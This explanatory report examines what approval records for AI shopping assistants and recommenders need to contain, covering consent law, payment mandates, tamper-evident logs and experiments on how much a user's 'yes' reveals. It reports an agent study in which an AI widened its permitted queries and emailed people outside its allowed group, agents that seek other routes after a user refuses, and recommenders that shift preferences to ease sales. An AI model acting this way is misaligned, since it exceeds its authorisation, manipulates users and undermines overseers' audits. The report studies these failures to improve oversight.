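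Making controls easier to find can increase their use. Mozilla's volunteers gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos when they had the extra button and 37 when they didn't. A few very active volunteers made that comparison unreliable, but without them the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was statistically significant. The volunteers had installed a tool for studying unwanted recommendations, so ordinary users would probably give less feedback in both cases. Instagram also seems to want its controls to be easier to find. In June 2026, its head, Adam Mosseri, showed prototypes that open Your Algorithm when the user pulls down on the feed or swipes up on a Reel, as The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) reported.

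## Records of approval: what they must contain

A saved preference for "noise-cancelling headphones for travel, around $240" looks the same whether the user typed it, agreed to it or never saw it. CLEAR keeps part of this history by storing users' edits separately from its own inferences. To check a particular change later, an auditor would need an approval record showing what change of goal the assistant proposed, how it presented the change, and how the user answered.

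### An entry for the headphone session

Suppose $240 models reach the top of the shopper's list, and the assistant stops to ask her to approve a new goal. The fields below are a proposal, and the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal before | Running headphones under $100, from her second message | Whether the change dropped a limit she had set |
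| Proposed goal | Noise-cancelling headphones for travel, up to $240 | What her "yes" referred to |
| Words and options shown | "Shall I look for noise-cancelling travel headphones, up to $240?" Buttons: "Yes" and "Keep my old search". Eight pairs on screen, from $190 to $240 | Whether the question mentioned the old limit, and whether she could see a cheaper pair |
| What prompted the change | The assistant's inference from two questions (noise, battery life) and a click on a $130 pair it had added | Whether the idea came from her words, an inference or a suggestion |
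| Answer | "Yes", by button, two seconds after the question appeared | Whether she agreed, refused or didn't reply |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:32:07 | Whether the ranking changed before she answered |
| System version | Assistant 5.3, ranking model of 28 November | Which other shoppers dealt with the same software |
| Queries and rankings that followed | A search for noise-cancelling travel headphones with no upper price. Top ten from $220 to $310 | Whether the assistant kept to the goal she approved |

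The last field shows that the assistant searched with no limit after she had agreed to $240. The third field shows that the question never mentioned the $100 she would be giving up. A shorter entry, such as "user approved new goal", would hide both faults.

The assistant's own software records what prompted the change, and it may wrongly label the assistant's suggestion as the shopper's idea. The entry should therefore link to the messages and clicks behind the label so that an auditor can check it.

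The company should also store refusals and unanswered questions. If the assistant proposed a higher limit four times and the shopper gave in the fourth time, a log that kept only approvals would show one question and one "yes". If she doesn't respond to an implicit confirmation, the entry should read "no reply", so that nobody treats her silence as approval, as RoomLine's rules did.

### Why the log needs the queries

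Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested an AI agent that sent marketing emails for a simulated asset manager in Hong Kong. The agent was permitted to email only existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. It had to find them by querying a database of 415 invented contacts, so its filters showed whom it was considering. A simulated manager then complained that it was reaching too few people, but never gave it permission to email anyone else.

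In all 15 runs with three such complaints, the agent dropped at least one of the three conditions from a query. It emailed people outside the permitted group in only two of those runs. With six complaints, it again widened a query in every run and emailed outsiders in four of 15. (The paper's abstract gives the figure of two for six complaints, but the detailed results give four.)

An auditor with only the list of recipients would have found no sign of the widened queries in most of these runs. The emails would have helped even less, because each was accurate and well written but went to some people who should not have received it.

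A wider query isn't always a fault. The agent often looked at the larger group and then refused to contact it, and a shopping assistant might reasonably search above $100 to tell a customer what more money would buy. But a shopping assistant usually shows the results of a query immediately, so a dropped condition can influence the customer right away. In the headphone session, the price limit had disappeared from the search before the assistant asked about it. The log should therefore start from the last goal the customer set herself and include the queries before and after the assistant's question.

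A record of approval should also include the query's results. In Voroshilov's pilot runs, the database ignored misspelled field names, so a query that seemed to filter the contacts returned all of them. Anyone reading the query alone would have thought the filter had worked.

Voroshilov tested one fictional firm and mainly one model, was the only person to judge the breaches, and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The breach rates may not apply elsewhere. The case for logging queries depends only on the weaker finding that an agent's searches can depart from its instructions while its visible actions follow them.

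### Proof of consent

When a company relies on consent to process someone's personal data, Article 7(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) already requires it to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. The article doesn't specify a format. The company might keep session details, a description of the steps the person went through and a copy of the text they saw, which would cover several fields of an approval record.

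The duty to prove consent concerns what a company does with personal data. If a shopper consents to recommendations based on her purchase history, the company must be able to prove it. If she later raises her price limit, she is changing what she is looking for, which usually needs no new consent. The duty also doesn't apply if the company relies on a legal ground other than consent, such as carrying out a contract.

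ISO/IEC's *Privacy technologies — Consent record information structure* (2023) gives companies a more detailed template. A consent record must identify the person, the privacy notice, its language, the purposes, the kinds of data, the companies responsible, where they will store the data and for how long. The company must also keep the version of the notice it presented, and record when and how it gave the notice and obtained consent.

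These requirements correspond to the proposed goal, the words shown, the answer and the time. They don't cover what prompted the company to ask, or which searches its system ran afterwards. But Pandit, Lindquist and Krog (2024) explain in *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* that companies may add their own fields, so a shop could build an approval record on this template. They also stress that a consent record can't by itself settle whether consent was valid, but holds or links to the information needed to judge that.

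The specification also describes a consent receipt, which the company can give the person to keep. According to Pandit and colleagues, no law requires companies to issue a receipt, and a receipt has only two required fields, an identifier and the version of its format. But ISO/IEC also says a receipt must contain enough for the person to make a complaint even if the company's own record is gone, and an identifier for a lost record would hardly be enough for that. A useful receipt for the headphone session would contain the old goal, the new goal and the full question.

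ISO made the specification free in 2025, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC TS 27560*, and is preparing a second edition as a full international standard. Voting on the second committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Structure of Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Processing Records*, closed in June 2026.

The GDPR may change as well. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on simplifying it. The main GDPR changes listed in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) concern matters such as pseudonymised data and excessive requests for information, and do not affect the duty to prove consent. The member states also dropped a plan to let people set their cookie preferences once, in the browser. None of this is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations can begin only once the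 European Parliament agrees its own position.

### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, deals with purchases that an AI agent makes for someone. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out these steps for a user who is present:

1. The shopping agent works out what the user wants and obtains a basket signed by the merchant.
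2. It drafts a checkout mandate for the basket and a payment mandate for the money.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the user both mandates and collects her signature. This screen must run on ordinary software, with no language model involved.
4. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment mandate before releasing them.
5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the basket. The mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the basket's contents, which would no longer match if anyone changed an item or a price.
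6. The merchant and the payment companies return receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute together with the mandates.

If the user won't be present, she signs a set of limits in advance, such as running headphones under $100. The agent later signs the final basket with its own key, and the other companies check the basket against her limits and would reject a $240 pair. This protects her better than a consent record does, because someone other than the agent can stop the purchase before payment.

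But the protocol doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Suppose a shopper starts at $100, and the assistant moves to $240 before showing her a mandate for a pair at that price. If she signs it, every check will succeed, and nothing in the mandate will show that she started at $100.

The checks are also less independent than they appear. AP2 allows one company to play several or all of the roles, and it lets the other parties accept a trusted agent provider's signature in place of the user's. A store that runs the assistant, the signing screen and the checkout is largely checking its own work.

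| Scheme | What is recorded | Who can verify it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 7(1) | Whatever the company needs to prove consent | Regulators and courts, from the company's evidence | A fixed format, and changes of goal |
| ISO/IEC consent record | Purposes, data, notice, time and manner of consent | Auditors and regulators with access, and the user if her receipt is detailed enough | What prompted the request, and later searches |
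| AP2 mandates | Signed basket or limits, payment and receipts | The merchant and the payment companies | The earlier goal, and the searches that led to the basket |

AP2 isn't yet an industry standard. Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards. The Alliance says it will review and further develop both AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard and Google. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes Verifiable Intent as a "tamper-proof log of user-authorized agent actions". Such a log might not include a search the user never authorised.

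EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is working on a similar system called Intent Services. The proposed system would let the companies involved in a payment register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during and after the transaction, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). This could help with disputes, since AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep mandates or how others can obtain them.

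All of these payment schemes concentrate on the purchase and keep a thinner record of the search and comparison that come before it. Yet in a survey that PYMNTS reports, 56% of consumers would let an AI agent search and compare products, while only 37% would let it authorise a payment.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommender systems on online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks. Under Article 27, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, a platform's terms and conditions must describe in plain language the main parameters of its recommender and any options users have to change them. The description must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* adds that platforms don't have to list every parameter and that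 this duty doesn't apply to search engines.

If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to choose between them and change their choice at any time. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires this control to be easy to reach from where the ranking appears. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling.

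None of these provisions requires a record of approved changes. A marketplace could explain its parameters and provide the control without recording why a shopper's price limit rose or whether anyone asked her about the change.

Article 40 gives regulators and approved researchers access to data from the largest platforms and search engines, which must also undergo a yearly outside audit. This access could be valuable, but only if a company kept approval records that include the questions users were asked. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. A shopper's conversation with an assistant isn't public, though, so that part of Article 40 wouldn't cover it.

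A case against TikTok may give platforms more reason to record where a preference came from. On 6 November 2026, the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok's feed draws people into streams of similar videos, even after they say they dislike the content. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that the Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to choose videos. To do that, TikTok would have to know which preferences were explicit, but it wouldn't necessarily have to keep the wording of any question. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

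### Privacy, storage and retention

A detailed log helps an auditor but exposes more about the user. Few people would mind a company keeping a record of their search for headphones, but the same fields could describe a search for a pregnancy test or for help with debts. The log would also contain the assistant's guesses about the user, some of them wrong. The GDPR's duty to prove consent doesn't entitle a company to collect more data than it needs for that proof, and the same limit would be sensible for records of approval.

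Companies can restrict who sees each part of a record. Under AP2, an agent must show each company only the limits it needs to check, so a merchant checking a basket needn't learn what else the user authorised. ISO/IEC suggests replacing names with pseudonyms. An auditor could then examine questions and rankings without knowing whose they were, although people sometimes identify themselves in what they type.

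The records should be cheap to store. Suppose a session takes up 10 kilobytes, enough for the text and several short rankings stored as product numbers and prices. If 300 million customers each had ten sessions a year, the records would take up about 30 terabytes a year, which is little for a company of that size. Screenshots would take far more space. The company would also have to keep old versions of its product descriptions, because a product number might later lead to a page the shopper never saw. Keeping old versions of the software is harder, which is a good reason to store the rankings instead of expecting an auditor to reproduce them.

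How long to keep an entry depends on how long the change has effects. For a single purchase, the company could delete the full rankings once the period for returns and disputes has passed. If the change produced a saved preference, the company could keep the two goals, the question, the prompt and the answer for as long as the preference affects recommendations. Any audit would have to take place before the rankings are deleted, because nobody could check without them whether the assistant had kept to the approved goal.

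A user may also want the record deleted. Someone who removes gambling from her interests may not want the company to keep proof that it was once there. But if the company deleted the record, she would lose the evidence that she had asked for the removal, which she might need if betting videos returned.

### Tampering by the company that holds the log

The company that keeps an approval record is often the one whose conduct an auditor wants to check. ISO/IEC requires companies to store consent records in a way that assures their integrity, but protecting receipts against changes is optional.

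A common method is to link the entries in a chain of hashes. The code for entry n is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and hₙ₋₁ is the code for the previous entry. If someone later changes "$100" to "$200" in one entry, its code changes, and so does every code after it.

The company could still alter an entry and recompute the whole chain. An auditor could detect this only if someone else held a code from before the change. The company could print the latest code on the shopper's receipt, or deposit one each day with an outside body. The auditor could then recompute the chain and compare the result with the saved codes.

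This method detects changes made after the company has handed over a code. It can't detect an entry that was false from the start, for example because the software labelled its own suggestion as the shopper's request. It also can't reveal a question that the software never logged. The shopper is the person most likely to notice either problem, if she receives a readable copy while she still remembers the conversation.

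## What an approval record shows about who changed the goal

Suppose a company has kept a complete record of the headphone session, and nobody has tampered with it. The record shows that the shopper pressed "Yes" when the assistant proposed noise-cancelling travel headphones up to $240. The company could argue from this that the new goal was her own:

1. She saw the proposed change.
2. She understood it.
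3. She could easily have refused it.
4. She would have refused a change she didn't want.
5. Therefore, the change she approved was her own.

A good record provides some evidence about the first three claims. For instance, it shows that she answered in two seconds. At a common reading speed of 240 words a minute, the ten-word question takes 2.5 seconds to read, so she may not have reached the price at the end. The fourth claim is about what she would have done if the assistant had proposed something she didn't want. Her "yes" can't establish that, so the company has to find out how people respond to unwanted changes.

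### Four changes that end in the same "yes"

| How the change came about | Did she see and understand it? | Could she easily refuse? | Would she have refused an unwanted change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She volunteered it | Yes, she described it herself | Yes | Very likely |
| The assistant suggested it and she welcomed it | Probably, if she asked about it first | Yes, while cheaper pairs were still on the screen | Likely |
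| She approved it by reflex | Probably not | Yes, but she didn't consider it | No |
| She approved it after hours of exposure had shifted her taste | Yes | Yes, though she may have forgotten the alternatives | Yes by her present taste, but she would have called this change unwanted at the start |

A shopper who says she has a long flight next month and will pay up to $240 gives better evidence that she changed the goal herself than one who says "yes" to a restatement. The remaining risk is that the assistant doesn't act on the change. Zhang and colleagues point out that conclusions drawn from an old goal can remain in use after the user has withdrawn it. For example, an assistant might accept her new budget but keep leaving out over-ear headphones because they are uncomfortable for running.

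The argument still works reasonably well if the assistant suggests noise cancelling and she likes the idea. *How do you know you won't like it* (2026) notes that recommendations can help people discover products they had overlooked but can also reinforce a bias. People also get ideas from friends and reviews, and we still consider the resulting choices their own. The record should still show that the assistant suggested noise cancelling, because her approval doesn't change where the idea came from.

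The argument fails when someone approves by reflex, because she hasn't taken in what she is approving. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they left 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, so the rise doesn't prove that the reviewers became careless, but the drop in comments suggests they were checking less.

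Refusing has to be effective as well as easy. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies permission. If a shopper says no to a higher limit and then sees the same $240 models under "popular choices", the refusal has had no effect.

The hardest case is a shopper who has spent three evenings looking at lists in which the prices kept rising, so $240 now seems normal to her. She reads the question, understands it and sincerely says yes, although she would have said no on the first evening. Every premise can be true of her now, and the system may still have produced the preference she is approving.

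### Whether people refuse what they didn't choose

Experiments on "choice blindness" cast doubt on the claim that people would refuse an unwanted change. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the original experiment, in which people picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs and then explained their choices. The researchers secretly swapped the photographs in three of the pairs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise justified a choice they had not made.

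*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated this with 50 people who compared answers written by AI, and they failed to report 91% of 200 swaps. They had little reason to care which answer they had preferred, so a shopper would probably be more alert to a change in her own budget. But people also miss some swaps on subjects they care about. In earlier studies of moral attitudes that Wu cites, they noticed only a third to a half of the swaps at the time.

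Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested a substituted goal in an experiment with 360 people. In one condition, the instruction was to cancel, but the assistant wrote a letter asking for a suspension. Three-quarters of the people who received this letter sent it. Of these 45 people, 34 then gave suspension as their own intention, while 11 still said they wanted to cancel. For those 11, sending the letter was poor evidence of what they wanted. The other 34 may have decided that suspension was wiser, or they may have adopted the letter's goal because they had already sent it. A record of what they sent could not show which.

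### How much a "yes" should change an auditor's mind

Approval is informative only if people approve wanted changes much more often than unwanted ones. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

odds after a "yes" = odds before × P(yes | wanted) / P(yes | unwanted)

If people approve 95% of the changes they want and 5% of those they don't, the likelihood ratio is 19, and a "yes" raises the probability that a change was wanted from 50% to 95%. If they approve 95% of both, the auditor learns nothing from a "yes" about whether the change was wanted.

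In the *Is That Clear?* experiment, which used an assistant's plans with errors planted in some of them, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted 76% of correct plans and 52% of faulty ones. If a plan is equally likely to be correct or faulty, an accepted plan has only about a 59% chance of being correct (0.76 / (0.76 + 0.52)).

Two other experiments allow similar estimates. In Yan's experiment, the people who reviewed every action approved 94% of the actions their task required. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding assistant that asked permission to run commands. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are probably safe.

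| What people approved | Approval when it was right | Approval when it was wrong | Probability it was right, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, after clarifying questions | 76% | 52% | 59% |
| Plans, without questions | 61% | 39% | 61% |
| Actions in a simulated day | 94% | 40% | 70% |
| Commands from a coding assistant | 97% | 86% | 53% |

The last two estimates are rough. In Yan's experiment, "wrong" means outside the task. Excluding the call to the airport, which most people allowed, lowers the approval rate to 32% and raises the probability to 74%. The coding figures combine testers, who had none of their own files at risk, with ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. People refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. At that later rate,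 a "yes" would raise a 50% probability only to 51%.

None of these experiments tested restated search goals, so the 59% figure applies to them only by analogy. A restated goal is much quicker to check than a 200-word plan. RoomLine's callers accepted only 1% of wrong explicit confirmations, so a "yes" can be strong evidence.

In *Is That Clear?*, whether people kept a faulty paragraph depended mostly on whether they noticed its error. They kept 24% of the faulty paragraphs whose error they later said they had noticed, and 92% of those whose error they said they had missed. They kept between 81% and 88% of sound paragraphs. If a paragraph was equally likely to be sound or faulty to begin with, the probability that it was sound, given that someone kept it, was about 78% if that person would have noticed an error and slightly under 50% if they would not. These estimates rely on people's memories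 of what they noticed.

A high refusal rate isn't enough to make approval informative either. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests they think harder about plans, which are more like restated goals. But if they rejected good and bad plans equally often, their approval would still be worthless as evidence.

### When the log puts the origin in the wrong place

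Even a goal that a user appears to volunteer may have begun with a different assistant. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) compared people's conversations with ChatGPT and four other assistants with the same people's later visits to twenty large online retailers. After an answer that recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to that store showed no sign that the person had followed a link from the assistant. A web search preceded 54% of the visits, about the usual share.

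Many of these searches repeated the assistant's suggestion. When an answer named a specific product, shoppers searched for that name 9.3% of the time, about 24 times the usual rate. To the store, such a shopper would look like an ordinary visitor who already knew what she wanted. But of the products shoppers viewed after an assistant named them, they had mentioned only 8% earlier in the conversation.

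Iannelli and Ai used several comparisons to rule out coincidence. On days when people opened a product page at the store named in their answer, 44% viewed a product from that answer. Only 1.5% viewed one from a matched answer, which someone else had received about the same store and kind of product. Visits to the named product also didn't rise around similarly busy moments when the person had received no such answer.

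However, people viewed the named product within a day of only about 2 answers in 100, compared with 0.02 in earlier weeks. The study is observational, covers visits rather than purchases, and doesn't report how many people took part. Some shoppers may already have had the product in mind without mentioning it.

Suppose ChatGPT suggests a specific pair of headphones, and a shopper types the name into a store's own assistant. The store's approval record would probably list the goal as hers. She may well have needed headphones, but the choice of that pair began in a conversation the store can't see. The store should therefore label the goal "typed by the user", which it can verify, and leave open whose idea the choice was.

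*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) finds the same path through search for brands. It also warns that a simple before-and-after comparison of shopping would make the opposite mistake and give the assistant too much credit, because people were generally more active online after talking to one. Their visits to news, social and video sites rose by about 8 percentage points.

### Estimating what someone would have wanted otherwise

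To judge whether a recommender has shifted someone's taste, an auditor needs to know how it would have developed without the recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to estimate this from past behaviour:

1. Collect the lists that people saw and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's preferences from that history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
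3. Simulate the future under a new recommender. The model predicts a choice from the next list, adds it to the history and repeats.
4. Simulate the same person with lists of random items, as a stand-in for having no recommender.
5. Compare how well the items chosen under the new recommender suit the two sets of preferences.

In simplified form, the measure of the shift is

D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜ′]

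where xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ the person's preferences under the recommender, and uₜ′ her preferences under random lists. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives its value to someone with those preferences. D is large when the items suit her new taste but would have been of little value to her otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users, whose preferences they could read directly. The table shows scores for the items these users chose under three recommenders.

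| What the recommender aimed for | Value by preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences under random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimized for long-term engagement scored best on the preferences users held at the time and worst on the other two measures. If it had asked these users to approve each change, they would have had good reason to say yes, and the approval record would have made it look like the best of the three.

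The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting preferences, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is. Their estimates were also less accurate when the model had to infer the preferences. The model still ranked the long-term recommender below the one with a penalty, but it estimated the long-term recommender's D at 3.53, when the true figure was 8.58. An auditor who relied on that estimate would have missed more than half of the shift.

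Random lists are also an imperfect substitute for having no recommender. A shopper shown random headphones might give up, or come to like something she would never have found in a shop. Some departures from this baseline are harmless or welcome, so Carroll and colleagues treat a departure only as a reason to investigate.

A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can change people's preferences, and found that each one either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious. The headphone session shows why a simple rule is hard to find. If the assistant keeps to what the shopper wanted on the first evening, she can't benefit from anything she learns, but if it goes by what she wants on the third, it has an incentive to make her want whatever is easiest to sell.

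There is some evidence of such shifts in people. Shi (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that receiving emotional support from an AI changed people's preferences even when they had not chosen the support. Emotional support is very different from shopping, however, and in 2022 Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence recommenders have in practice.

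### Ways to strengthen the evidence

The assistant can present the choice neutrally by stating the old and new goals together and giving both answers equally prominent buttons. This helps people understand the choice, but it isn't enough, because Yan's prompts were already neutral. A company can measure the tendency to say yes by asking one random group "Shall I raise the limit to $240?" and another "Shall I keep the limit at $100?" If 70% say yes to the first and 55% to the second, at least 25% of people would have said yes to whichever question they were asked.

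**Occasional decoys.** A decoy is a restatement that the company knows is wrong. Just after a shopper says "under $100", the assistant might ask whether she wants running headphones up to $200. If she says yes, the assistant must correct the mistake and keep the original limit. About 400 decoys, each shown to a different user, would estimate the approval rate to within five percentage points, though no single user should see enough decoys to give a reliable rate of her own. Decoys test attention, so a shopper whose taste has shifted could catch every one and still sincerely approve $240 headphones. Users who felt tricked could also lose trust in the company.

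A shopper who approved a new goal by reflex might answer differently if asked again the next day, but her second answer isn't independent of her first. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan in which people thought they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see. Their choices were arbitrary, yet they later rated the "chosen" options more highly. The effect disappeared when they believed a computer had chosen. Pressing "Yes" could similarly make a shopper like the new goal more, so a later question should at least offer the old goal on equal terms.

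An answer that a user gives before seeing any examples is harder for the system to influence. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people's guesses about how they would rate a particular film predicted their later ratings better than all the machine signals combined. A shop could ask a shopper how much she expects to value noise cancelling before showing her any examples, and keep the answer for comparison. But people left most of the film prompts unanswered, so the shop would have this baseline for only some shoppers.

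Comparing shoppers who saw a suggestion with shoppers who didn't helps estimate how many approvals it caused. Suppose 30% of shoppers who see a $130 model later approve a higher limit, but only 12% of a randomly chosen group who don't see it raise theirs. If the suggestion never discourages anyone from spending more, it caused three in five of the approvals (18 of the 30 percentage points). Services may already have suitable data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix's exploration experiments, which vary what people see nearly at random, to estimate what they would otherwise have chosen.

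Such a comparison gives the best evidence of a system's influence, but only on groups of shoppers. It can't show which shoppers would have raised their limits anyway, and it doesn't separate welcome suggestions from unwelcome ones.

### Tests of approval records as audit evidence

No published study appears to have tested whether approval records from search or recommendation can distinguish a user's own change of goal from one the system caused. The closest evidence comes from software development. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of a London start-up where every change to the main code needed approval from someone other than its author. In the strictest period, all 263 changes made by people or their AI agents had a valid approval on record. For 71 of them, the only approval was one an AI agent had submitted through Manji's own account.

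Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which. The platform recorded them all as ordinary approvals by Manji. It also lost the meaning of some approvals that did come from people. One engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fixed a related problem, and both went ahead without the fix. A record of a shopper's "yes, but only if they fold" could lose the condition in the same way.

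Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, suggests deciding before an audit exactly what claim the records should settle, which records count and who writes them. An example is the claim that every price limit raised in November followed a "yes" from the shopper. One clear exception would contradict it, but to support it, an auditor would also need a source outside the assistant's control that would reveal any unrecorded increase. None of these records could settle whether every increase was the shopper's own choice, because a logged confirmation doesn't show what the person understood or intended. Zhao has not tested the method.

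A direct test would need sessions in which researchers knew the cause of each change. They could randomly assign shoppers to three groups, telling the first about an upcoming flight, showing the second increasingly expensive lists, and adding decoys to the third group's sessions. Some auditors would then see only the approval records and judge which changes were the shoppers' own. Others would judge from the old and new goals alone, and comparing the two sets of auditors' accuracy would show how much the rest of the record helped.
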